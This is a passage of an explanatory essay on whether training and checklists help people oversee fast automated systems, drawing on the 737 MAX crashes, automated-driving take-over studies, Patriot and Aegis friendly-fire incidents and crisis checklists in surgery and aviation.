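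Boeing's simulator tests also presented the failure in an unrealistically simple form. Engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement, so pilots did not get the other warnings that such a sensor would trigger. Casner found a similar gap between drills and less familiar versions of the same emergency, but Boeing used the easy version to justify a design.

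On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor giving faulty readings. The captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. Then MCAS began pushing the nose down. It did this more than 20 times in roughly the last six minutes, and the crew countered each push until the final few, when their corrections were too small. All 189 people on board died.

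A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They too countered several movements before they noticed the pattern. The captain then used the cutout switches to turn the system off, turned it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. The crew flew to their destination with manual trim.

On both of these flights, the crew could delay disaster by countering each movement, which gave them several minutes to find the lasting solution. Only one crew found it, and the difference had little to do with responding in under four seconds. Before the Lion Air crash, most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS, so the accident isn't evidence that proper training would have failed. It does show that a crew can respond repeatedly, and often adequately, without making the choice that ends the emergency.

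Even if training leads people to the correct choice, they may make it too late. In November 2018, the FAA ordered an expanded version of the runaway-stabiliser procedure, with a description of the symptoms and an instruction to leave the switches in cutout. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 faced a similar failure. They only partly countered the first stabiliser movement. After the second, they discussed the cutout switches and, judging by the flight data, used them. But the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to hold it level. About 32 seconds before impact, the data show brief electric trim inputs, which suggest that the switches were no longer in cutout. MCAS acted again five seconds later, and all 157 people on board died.

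The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It wanted manufacturers to examine every alert that could accompany a failure, then change the design, procedures or training where needed. It also asked the FAA to develop ways to test assumptions about how pilots respond, and to require systems that direct crews to the most urgent action.

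An average response time would be a poor basis for such a test. If the times from the 14 cockpit transcripts followed a lognormal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, about 30% of responses would come within four seconds and 69% within ten. These figures are rough, and they describe a mixture of events, none of them an MCAS failure. But they are far below what US authorities expected of crews. Polek (2019), in *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes*, reports that the authorities concluded 99 of 100 crews could react successfully within ten seconds. Even a small failure rate can mean many accidents across a large fleet, as the 15 projected crashes in the headline show.

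### What regulators have changed

The US Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Under a provision of the Act, published by GovInfo, a manufacturer seeking a new or amended certificate for a covered aeroplane must show that it used "realistic assumptions" about the time pilots need to respond. The requirement takes effect the day after regulators issue certain regulations under the Act.

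The FAA has also replaced the 1988 guidance that Boeing used for its safety assessments. The new version, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes acceptable ways of meeting the rules, but manufacturers may use others. A certification memorandum for large aeroplanes, reproduced in IFAirworthy's *Human Factors Consideration in Aircraft and System Functional Hazard Assessments*, offers a more structured way to check assumptions about crews. It covers how pilots recognise a failure and diagnose it, two steps where the drills in Casner's study fell short.

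The results also depend on which pilots are tested. In a small study that the Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2023, airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to unreliable airspeed. A system that gives a test pilot just enough time would leave many airline crews too little. Cardosi and colleagues report that US law now requires certain evaluations to include airline pilots with different levels of experience. The manufacturers' association GAMA made 15 recommendations after the MAX accidents, and its Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group followed up with guidance in 2024 on predicting crew errors and in 2025 on choosing representative pilots.

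These changes concern the estimate of how long pilots need to respond and don't make pilots faster. But a realistic estimate can show that a design depends on a response that training is unlikely to produce.

### Drivers who have to take the wheel

Most drivers get far less training than pilots, and a car can leave its lane within a second or two. Researchers measure the take-over time, usually from when the car signals the driver to take over or a hazard appears until the driver starts to steer or brake. The average in simulators is typically a few seconds but varies widely with the situation.

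The largest meta-analysis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), combined average take-over times from 129 studies. The cars in these studies had at least "level 2" automation, meaning they could steer and control their speed at the same time. The researchers compared conditions within the same experiment, looked for patterns across experiments, and fitted a statistical model to the results.

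All three methods agreed on several influences. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster when:

- the situation was more urgent;
- they were not holding a phone or other device, or doing a task that took their eyes off the road;
- the car alerted them with sound or vibration, instead of only a visual signal or none;
- they had already experienced a take-over earlier in the experiment.

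Age had no consistent effect. The influence of urgency suggests that slow drivers could sometimes respond faster. Someone with ten seconds to spare may finish reading a message before taking the wheel. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future research separate drivers' ability to take over from their motivation. Practice should mainly improve ability, so a course could help in urgent situations even if it makes little difference to the average time in relaxed ones.

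The best sign in the meta-analysis that practice works is that drivers benefit from an earlier take-over, but this benefit reflects both learning and expectation. A driver who has just had to grab the wheel has learned what the alarm means and how the car responds, but also suspects that it will happen again and may be watching the road with both hands ready. The learning might last for months, while the suspicion will probably fade after a few quiet journeys. Landman's team dealt with a similar problem by giving both groups of pilots an unrelated surprise before the main test.

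The finding also concerns drivers who had actually taken over, so it gives little support to a carmaker that offers buyers a leaflet or a video instead of practice. Either one could at least teach buyers what the alarm sounds like.

Even a modest gain in speed could matter. Suppose, as an invented example, that take-over times are lognormal with a median of 2.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, and that practice cuts the median to 2 seconds. With a two-second window, as at the roadworks, the share of drivers who act in time rises from 33% to 50%. With four seconds, it rises from 83% to 92%, which halves the share who fail. The slowest 5% would still take more than 4.5 seconds after training.

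Research can easily overlook those slow drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the meta-analysis used average times, so individual drivers could have taken much longer, and that the outliers are the ones who crash. The average and the spread tend to rise and fall together, so a change that lowers the average will often help the slower drivers too, but a carmaker would need to measure their times directly to be sure.

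Martens and Zhang also note that the meta-analysis covered how quickly drivers took over, but not how well. A driver who grabs the wheel after one second and swerves into the next lane has a shorter take-over time than one who checks the mirror and brakes smoothly after three. Training that rewards speed alone could encourage fast but unsafe reactions. A proper trial would record steering, braking and near-collisions as well as take-over time, and compare practising take-overs with reading instructions and with no training.

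To find out whether the gains last, researchers would have to bring the drivers back after several months and judge them on their first take-over that day. Later take-overs would be less informative because even untrained drivers would have had some practice by then. The first take-over may also be the only one that matters on the road, where it can follow months of uneventful driving.

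## What has retraining done for missile defence crews?

Air-defence crews have overseen fast automated systems for decades, often with only seconds to intervene. They may watch a radar picture for weeks without seeing anything dangerous, then have to decide almost at once whether a track (the radar's record of one moving object) is an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft. Major General Michael Vane, the head of the US Army's air-defence branch, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After the Army's Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, he asked how crews could be vigilant at the right time.

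The US Navy and US Army have both tried to improve crew training after shooting down the wrong aircraft. Their experience is the longest real-world test of training for this kind of oversight, although neither service has tested the training in a proper experiment.

### The Vincennes and the Navy's research

In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and guides defensive missiles towards them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, report that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, amid intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another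 American warship, USS Stark, the year before.

The crew would have done better to trust the machine. Training them only to be wary of automation would not have addressed this mistake and could have made it more likely.

The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, summarise what the Navy concluded after more than ten years of research:

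- Good decisions in battle depend mainly on situation awareness, which means noticing what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Operators with marginal skills cannot achieve this, however sophisticated their equipment.
- Aegis training has to develop adaptive decision-making, the ability to handle ambiguous situations that routine drills do not cover.
- Crews need to train as teams aboard ship, because competent individuals do not automatically make a competent crew.

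These conclusions are useful for deciding what to teach, but they do not measure how many wrong engagements the teaching would prevent. The Army faced the same questions 15 years later.

### How Patriot came to fire by itself

Patriot, which the Army has used since the early 1980s, can operate in two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies and ranks threats but fires only with an operator's approval. In automatic mode, it fires at whatever meets its criteria unless an operator vetoes the launch.

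*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes switching to automatic mode as "trading" control to the computer. In shared control, the person and the computer handle different parts of the task at the same time. A crew that trades control has to judge when to hand it over and when to take it back.

According to Hawley, Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and the radar picture is more cluttered. Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and in its first guidance the Army told crews not to use it. The mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement in progress.

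The Gulf War of 1991 made the Army confident in Patriot's automatic mode, although analysts have disputed how many Iraqi Scud missiles the system really stopped. Crews used the mode against Scuds because intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to take part in each step. In 1992 Hawley wrote a working paper on the dangers of this kind of automation and urged caution about the automatic mode, without success. The Army then reduced both the experience of its crews and the training it gave them. By 2002, Kahn and colleagues report, official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

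### The two shoot-downs of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot unit's computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The rules allowed the unit to defend itself against such a missile. The unit had less than ten seconds to decide, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). It fired and destroyed the aircraft.

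Commanders apparently wanted a second look before the next launch. They kept the system in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". The second accident happened under this arrangement:

1. Electromagnetic interference led the radar to report a ballistic missile that did not exist.
2. The tactical director at battalion level, who wanted to be prepared, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready."
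3. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
4. The interceptor used its own seeker to look for the missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it.

Three airmen died in the two shoot-downs. The tactical director either did not know that returning the launchers to ready would fire one of them or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

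American Patriot units engaged 11 targets in that war. They intercepted nine ballistic missiles and fired on two friendly aircraft, so 18% of their engagements were friendly fire. That is a terrible record, but 18% is not the crews' error rate, because it excludes all the friendly aircraft they correctly left alone.

Requiring a person to approve each launch might not have prevented the 2003 Patriot incidents. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of them, the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed an engagement with a misidentified track.

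### What the Army had taught its crews

Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain how the Army had got into this position. Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the investigations, interviewing specialists and watching crews train. The team traced the accidents to decisions that engineers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Engineers had given operators the kind of tasks left over from automation that Bainbridge warned about, without finding out whether people could do them.

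Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Operator training did not cover this, and the culture around Patriot encouraged crews to trust the system without question. Operators can hardly learn when to doubt a system if their training leaves out its known faults.

The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for "rote drills" that left little room for judgement. It called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". That standard was a certificate called Table VIII, which qualified a crew for duty. Specialists told Hawley's team that the certificate amounted to a learner's permit. A certified crew could handle situations where everything was as it appeared, but might struggle with anything else. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts, in the batteries and at battalion level.

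Hawley also found, in reviewing 20 years of Patriot assessments, that signs of the problems that contributed to the 2003 accidents had appeared in earlier tests. Officials had most often dismissed them as isolated training issues to be fixed later, but most were never fixed. Calling a problem a training issue had let the Army carry on without changing either the machine or the training.

### What the Army changed

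After 2003, the Army accepted that the system can be wrong, which Hawley considers the most important change. It increased oversight of engagement decisions, added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses, and taught trainees how to question the system's identification of a track. It also tested a larger command post for each battalion, similar in concept to the combat information centre on a Navy ship, because two people in a van no longer seemed enough to run an air battle.

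Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a new control setting called Weapon Safe, under which operators must explicitly consent to each engagement. It gives crews the control they had tried to get by putting launchers on standby, without the misleading term "ready". To Hawley's mild surprise, such design changes increased the need for training, because they altered the tactics crews had to learn.

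Other things barely changed. Courses did not become substantially longer, and the Army kept moving people to new posts before they were proficient.

The combat record cannot show whether the changes worked. After the second shoot-down, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, and they did not fire again in that war. Even a long record without friendly fire would be weak evidence. If every engagement still carried the 2003 risk of 18%, crews would have an 11% chance of completing another 11 without hitting a friendly aircraft. That chance would fall below 5% only with 15 such engagements in a row, and the Air Force's restrictions, rather than the training, could explain the result.

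Field tests are more informative. In 2006 an Army unit tested new Patriot software that was meant to correct many of the faults behind the 2003 accidents. Hawley's team watched the unit prepare for months and complete its training events without reaching its performance goals. During the test, friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were still "all-too-frequent". The Army's evaluators concluded that the upgraded system required more of operators than the training standard provided. The Pentagon's chief weapons tester said much the same about a later Patriot test. In 2017 Hawley reported that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when unexpected events put operators in situations they had not trained for.

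These tests show that the Army's modest retraining did not solve the problem. They are poor evidence about thorough retraining, because the crews never received it.

### Routine and adaptive expertise

Thorough retraining would have to develop two kinds of skill, which Hawley and Mares call routine and adaptive expertise. Routine expertise is the ability to perform reliably when there is little ambiguity, and adaptive expertise is the ability to recognise something unusual and work out what to do about it. Routine expertise is enough for a Patriot crew to shoot down a ballistic missile that the radar has correctly identified, but the crew would need adaptive expertise to suspect that a missile on the screen does not exist.

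The Boeing 747 pilots who struggled with unfamiliar versions of familiar emergencies had the first kind of expertise but too little of the second.

Hawley and Mares would train for routine expertise first, because crews need to know the basics before they can spot exceptions. They would then make the scenarios ambiguous and surprising, and have an instructor who is an expert at the job explain after each one what the crew got right or wrong, and why. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also recommended including "unbriefed surprises". But Hawley and Mares warn against simply adding the events of 2003 to the course, since the next war will bring different ones. The Berlin experiments with faulty decision aids also support this warning.

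This kind of training takes a lot of time. Hawley and Mares cite an estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert in any complex activity. Formal courses and practice on the job both count. At 20 hours of relevant practice a week, it would take about five years. The estimate is a rule of thumb that wasn't derived from Patriot crews, but even half that much practice would be hard to fit in when the Army keeps moving people to new posts.

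Retraining also takes many scenarios. Hawley and Mares say that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same trainees, who begin to recognise it and play to win. So a crew that ran two scenarios a week would need about 35 new ones a year.

Hawley's team and the Army's air-defence school tried out a course along these lines with members of a working Patriot unit. Armed Forces Journal reported that the training performed well and was well received. The article gives no scores, so readers cannot tell whether the course would have prevented any shoot-downs. Units were later able to buy the extra training equipment, but there was little follow-up on the new teaching method, which the team considered the most important part.

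### Could any crew be adequately trained?

There are two ways to read this history. The first is that the Army has never given training a fair chance, and the repeated errors in tests are what one would expect from undertrained crews. Hawley has argued for most of this in report after report.

The other reading is that the job itself is the problem. Hawley, who questions what "adequately trained" can mean here, writes that people are very poor at supervisory control, partly because of the vigilance decrement, and that it is unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably with a complex system. Simulator practice is also hard to design for extreme situations, when a skilled person is most needed.

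Hawley's two views are consistent if expertise is necessary for the job but not sufficient. An untrained crew will approve whatever the computer recommends, which makes the system fully automatic in practice. A highly trained crew will sometimes do better, but perhaps not reliably enough for a weapon that can destroy an airliner.

Training looks more promising for one of the two shoot-downs of 2003 than for the other. The order to bring the launchers to ready was a mistake about how the system worked. A short lesson, a clearer command or the Weapon Safe setting might each have prevented it. Training looks less promising in the Tornado case, because the crew had under ten seconds to discover that the computer was wrong. Expertise could have helped mainly by giving the crew a reason for doubt before the track appeared, if they knew that the system sometimes misclassified tracks and that friendly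 aircraft were due in the area. But acting on that doubt would have meant accepting the risk that the next such track really was a missile aimed at their own radar.

Hawley still considers automatic fire clearly necessary against mass missile attacks, but wants "prudent use", in which crews learn from experience when the system deserves trust and when it needs closer scrutiny. Some organisations do stay alert for years in dangerous and unpredictable work. Hawley's examples are nuclear submarines, air traffic control facilities and aircraft carrier flight decks. They show that an institution can sustain this attitude, although their crews mostly do the work themselves instead of watching a machine do it.

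### The same kind of machine in the Navy

If institutions matter this much, two services with similar machines should get different results. Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, both of which can fire without human input while a person can still stop them.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Can it fire unless a person stops it? | Yes, in automatic engagement mode | Yes, under a setting called Auto-Special |
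| Official preference | Automatic engagement by default (2002 guidance) | Decisions by people |
| Who identifies a track? | The computer, in automatic mode | Several qualified officers and sailors, who can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode |
| Message of the training | React quickly and trust the system | Parts of the system can fail, so keep learning |
| Notable disaster | Tornado and F/A-18, 2003 | Iran Air flight 655, 1988 |

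Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's doctrine and training can lead its crews to rely more on the machine or more on their own judgement, and that accidents happen either way. The first point is persuasive for Patriot crews, who behaved much as their training and guidance encouraged them to.

The comparison can't show which approach is safer, because there have been only a few disasters and the two services face different threats with crews of different sizes. The machines also differ somewhat. Aegis crews can switch on several automatic identification functions separately, while Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing. The controls may therefore explain part of what looks like a difference in culture.

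The evidence for the Navy's scepticism also needs careful reading. Kahn and colleagues quote a Navy training manual from 1991, three years after the Vincennes disaster, so the manual may reflect lessons from that event. It warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might not be working. But if time was short and no correct reply came, it told crews, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew that followed this advice could distrust its equipment and still shoot down a friendly aircraft.

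### The Gettysburg

*Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) counts at least four American fighter jets lost to apparent friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran. US Central Command attributed the loss of three F-15Es on 2 March to Kuwaiti air defences, but *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) reports that a Kuwaiti fighter may have been responsible. The fourth jet, an F-16, was lost on 4 December to what Central Command called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft (CBS News, *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). No full inquiry into either incident has appeared, and possibly neither involved a missile crew on the ground or at sea.

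The most recent American case with published findings happened in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. The Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the ships around the carrier Harry S. Truman, which were under attack from Houthi drones and missiles. The Gettysburg fired at two of the Truman's F/A-18s as they were returning to land on the carrier. One crew ejected before the missile hit their jet, and the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

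The Navy's inquiry, released in December 2025, found problems with both the people and the equipment. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes it at length. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and took no part in planning that night's air strikes. Air Force Times reports that an official complained to investigators that the group's joint training at sea had lasted just two days, leaving no time to try another method when one failed.

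Meanwhile, two systems that could have shown the crew which aircraft were friendly kept failing. Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) sends a coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and Link 16 is a data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions. Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship had also kept its radar coverage reduced until shortly before the engagements so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on the group's early-warning aircraft had problems too.

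The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift took over in the Gettysburg's combat information centre while the jets were returning. Nobody on the new shift knew that IFF was malfunctioning. The crew believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed, so the jets appeared as unknown contacts, and the crew took them for anti-ship missiles.

Investigators put most of the blame on the captain and called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology and for failing to voice concerns. The Patriot crews had also relied too much on technology, but this crew did so even though the Navy's training was supposed to favour human judgement.

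The Navy's own summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), attributes the accident to a lack of integrated training, of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser and of cohesion across the group. It does not mention the equipment, so anyone who read only the summary would think that training dealt with the whole problem. But a Navy official told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. The Navy has spent over $55 million since the accident on correcting faults in Aegis, and has also started 15 training initiatives.

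Fixing either the equipment or the training might have prevented the accident, so it makes no sense to assign each a percentage of the blame. With working IFF, the screens would probably have marked the jets as friendly, and this crew would probably have held its fire. With the same faulty equipment, a crew that had trained and planned with the carrier might have expected the jets and noticed the other signs that they were friendly. The investigators thought the captain could have understood and made up for both the faulty systems and the crew's lack of proficiency.

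The wider record gives some support to the Navy's emphasis on people. More than 30 of its warships took part in the fighting, and the IFF fault was not confined to the Gettysburg, but the Navy shot down only one jet there, the one the inquiry examined. The other ships may have been better prepared, but they may also have had milder faults or fewer friendly jets approaching during an attack.

The events after the launch are better evidence of a failure in teamwork. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the officer in charge of the watch didn't give an order to cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times. That is a long time in missile defence, and a crew can practise responding to a call like that.

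The new shift did not know that IFF had failed that night. Training can teach operators that IFF sometimes fails and what to check when it does, but somebody on the previous shift had to tell them about this particular fault.

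## Do checklists help when time is short?

The Gettysburg's new shift could have learned about the IFF fault from a single line on a handover list, such as "Which identification systems are down?" A checklist lets people read the steps of a procedure instead of recalling them, which helps because stress makes recall harder and people forget procedures they rarely use. *Impact of Critical Event Checklists on Anaesthetist Performance* cites research in which people who had passed a life-support course failed a retest as little as four months later.

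A handover list is a routine checklist, which people use on ordinary days to prevent trouble. The best-known routine checklist in medicine is the World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist, which surgical teams go through before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The surgeon Atul Gawande, who led a research programme on such lists, reports in *Development Validation and Implementation of Customized Checklists for Safe Surgery* that major complications and deaths fell by more than a third in an eight-centre pilot study.

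Crisis checklists are for emergencies such as a cardiac arrest or an engine failure. Someone has to choose the right list, find it and read it while the situation gets worse.

Pilots must do a few emergency actions from memory because there is no time to open the handbook first. Airlines call these memory items. In *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items*, Au describes a test of how well Boeing 737 pilots remember them without revising. Sixteen airline pilots talked through five emergencies in front of a poster of the cockpit, believing the research was about alerts. Au excluded one who guessed the real purpose. The other 15 were under no stress, but they made 23 errors in choosing a checklist and often added steps of their own. When the symptoms pointed to a surging engine, only two found the right checklist, one of them after the experimenter let slip the word "surging".

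One of the five emergencies was a runaway stabiliser, which Boeing later expected 737 MAX crews to recognise and respond to by carrying out the procedure from memory. One pilot chose the wrong checklist for it. Four pilots added steps such as trying the electric trim switches, and one of those four would also have engaged the other autopilot.

### The operating-theatre trial

In *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists*, Arriaga, Bader and Wong (2013) tested crisis checklists on 17 operating-theatre teams from three Boston-area hospitals. The teams faced 106 crises in a simulated theatre, including cardiac arrests, heavy bleeding and severe allergic reactions. Each team had a set of checklists for a randomly chosen half of its crises and worked from memory in the other half. Reviewers watched the recordings and scored whether the teams had carried out 47 key steps from medical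 guidelines.

The teams missed 23% of the life-saving steps when they worked from memory and 6% when they had the checklists. Every team did better with them. The gap hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for the hospital, the type of crisis, and learning or fatigue over the day.

The difference is larger than it may sound, because a patient usually needs all the steps. If a crisis has six steps and teams miss each one independently, a team that misses 23% of steps would complete all six in 21% of crises, compared with 69% for a team that misses 6%.

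The participants were working professionals, so they probably didn't miss most of the steps out of ignorance. These crises are fairly common at a large hospital, but an individual clinician rarely sees one. Training can't easily fix this, because a hospital would have to drill everyone in a dozen emergencies every few months. The checklists gave these teams much of the benefit of that training without the repeated drills.

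However, the trial probably shows checklists at their best. The lists were beside the anaesthesia machine and at the nurse's station, the teams knew something would go wrong, and the researchers had written the lists for crises of this kind. The researchers also measured whether teams carried out each step, but not how many real patients would have survived. Even under these conditions, some participants started with a checklist and put it down in the middle of the crisis.

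Other simulations had mostly similar results. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* describes two. A written aid cut missed critical steps from 33% to 10% in a simulation on a surgical ward, and raised the number of key actions from seven to nine in one in intensive care. The gain can be small when people already know the emergency well. *Evaluation of anesthesiology residents in the diagnosis and control of malignant hyperthermia* tested 15 pairs of trainee anaesthetists on a rare and dangerous reaction to anaesthetics. The pairs with a poster or an app scored higher, but the unaided pairs still averaged 81% on technical skills and missed none of the essential treatments.

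### From the simulator to the hospital

After the trial, Gawande's team helped three hospital organisations, two of them American, adapt and introduce the checklists. They trained 362 clinicians in sessions of about two hours, each with one simulated crisis without the checklists and one with them. The share who felt comfortable reading the steps aloud to colleagues rose from 64% before the session to 91% afterwards. Using a checklist therefore takes some training, because a crew has to settle who fetches it, who reads it and when.

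Six to nine months after the checklists reached the operating theatres, the team surveyed staff at the two American organisations. Of the 645 people who replied, 83% knew the checklists were there and 64% had looked through them, but only 17% had been involved in a case where they used one. Some of that use was for teaching or planning.

Only 19% of the staff answered, and those who liked the checklists may have been more likely to reply. If none of the others had used them, the figure for all staff would be about 3%. The survey also did not count crises in which nobody used a checklist, so it can't show whether 17% is low or reflects how rarely crises happen. Clebone, Klock and colleagues (2025), in *Why are critical event checklists not always used in the perioperative setting?*, also note that clinicians use such aids inconsistently even when they are available, and suggest unfamiliarity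 as one possible reason.

Introducing the checklists had some benefits even where people did not use them. One American site discovered that it had no quick way to summon help and equipment, so it set up a system to call for both with a single page. The third organisation, in a poorer country, used the lists to argue for drugs and equipment that its theatres lacked.

### Do checklists slow people down?

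Au describes an airline study of emergency descents, which crews make when the cabin loses pressure. Crews who used the checklist took longer to complete the procedure but reached a safe altitude sooner. Crews working from memory occasionally forgot to deploy the speedbrake, which makes the aircraft descend faster. The descent was long enough that missing this step added more time than the few seconds of reading.

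The medical evidence on speed is harder to interpret. The 2026 review *Airway Management in the ICU and Emergency Department in Resource-Limited Settings* concludes that simple aids reduce omissions and help teams move sooner to an effective rescue when a patient cannot breathe. In one study included in the 2025 systematic review *Emergency Airway Management*, the median time clinicians took to decide to cut into the front of the neck to open an airway fell from about 102 seconds in an early simulation to 76 seconds in a later one. The median time for the whole procedure fell from 225 seconds to about 152.

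The clinicians were trained in between, so these figures cannot separate the effect of a written aid from that of practice. The review attributes the faster procedure to quicker deliberation, but the median deliberation time fell by only about 26 seconds, while the median total time fell by about 74. Subtracting medians gives only a rough estimate of the time saved elsewhere, but the clinicians may well have become faster at the manual steps too.

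How a list presents its steps also matters. Another study in the same review compared two guides to managing a difficult airway, a simple visual one called the Vortex and a more conventional algorithm from the American Society of Anesthesiologists. Participants using the Vortex scored 94% for completeness, compared with 64% for those using the algorithm, and they rated the task as less mentally demanding. A hospital that buys a checklist may therefore benefit much less from it than Arriaga's teams did from theirs.

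### Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 struck a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The captain took control, and 17 seconds after the strike he called for the checklist for a failure of both engines. The first officer already had it out, because he had just finished his training on the aircraft and knew where to look.

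The checklist was three pages long, and Airbus had written it for failures above 20,000 feet. Airliners spend most of their time at such heights, so Airbus had reasoned that a double failure was most likely to happen there. It had not considered writing one for low altitude. NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) shows how badly the list suited the situation:

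- It called for a speed of 300 knots to restart the engines, which the aircraft was too low and too slow to reach.
- Its first part alone contained three waits of 30 seconds each. The crew had 195 seconds between calling for the checklist and hitting the river, so the waits would have used up nearly half of them.
- Its instructions for landing on water came at the end, and the crew never reached them.

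The crew completed about a third of the checklist. They finished nine of the 15 steps in the first part and none in the other two parts, according to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines and had no way of knowing that no pilot could have restarted them.

Immediately after the strike, the captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator that the checklist did not mention until its eleventh step. This kept the electrical power on and preserved the automatic protection against a stall, and all 155 people on board survived. The pilots would not have reached that step if they had followed the checklist in order.

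The captain's training had not prepared him for this emergency either. US Airways practised double engine failures from 25,000 feet, and in the simulator one engine always restarted eventually. He credited the airline's teaching of general priorities, such as keeping control of the aircraft and landing as soon as the situation permits. The checklist and the drill assumed the same kind of emergency, so neither could make up for what the other left out.

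The NTSB recommended a checklist for double engine failure at low altitude, along with low-altitude practice. It also recommended guidelines for writing emergency checklists, covering their length, the order of critical items and the use of "gates". A gate is a line that directs the crew to another part of the list when a condition holds, for example straight to the landing steps if the aircraft is below 3,000 feet. Gates would let one list serve both a crew with 20 minutes and a crew with three, as long as it was written with both situations in mind.

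Checklist writers cannot anticipate every emergency. The NTSB cites *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2005), which drew on voluntary reports from pilots. In those reports, crews handled over 86% of "textbook" emergencies well, meaning those with a good checklist, but only about 7% of the others. Part of this gap must exist because emergencies without a checklist tend to be stranger and harder, so a checklist for each of them would not have fully closed it.

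### The wrong list, or no time to finish it

*Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* (Burian) compares what checklist writers expect with what happens in the cockpit. Writers expect crews to know which checklist they need, but a crew may see a low-oil-pressure warning and reach for the low-oil-pressure checklist when the whole engine has stopped. Writers also expect crews to be able to find the right checklist. Before all 301 people on board a Saudi Arabian airliner died in 1980, the crew spent several minutes searching the "Abnormal" section of the handbook for a cargo-fire checklist that was in the "Emergency" section.

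Sometimes crews find the right checklist but don't have time to finish it. The smoke and fire checklists that the crew of Swissair flight 111 used in 1998 could have taken 30 minutes or more to complete, and the aircraft crashed about 20 minutes after the crew first noticed a strange smell. Burian also found a paper checklist for electrical failure that was 12 pages long.

Electronic checklists can solve some of these problems. When an alert appears, the aircraft's computer can automatically display the matching list and keep track of skipped steps. But an electronic list that reads the aircraft's sensors also gives the crew a reason not to look at the instruments.

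*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) compared two kinds of electronic checklist with a paper one in a simulated engine emergency. An electronic checklist recommended shutting down the wrong engine, and 75% of its users did so, compared with 25% of those using paper. Later experiments on automation bias found the same kind of error, called a commission error, in students and pilots. Crews using paper had to check the state of the engines themselves, and that extra work seems to have protected many of them.

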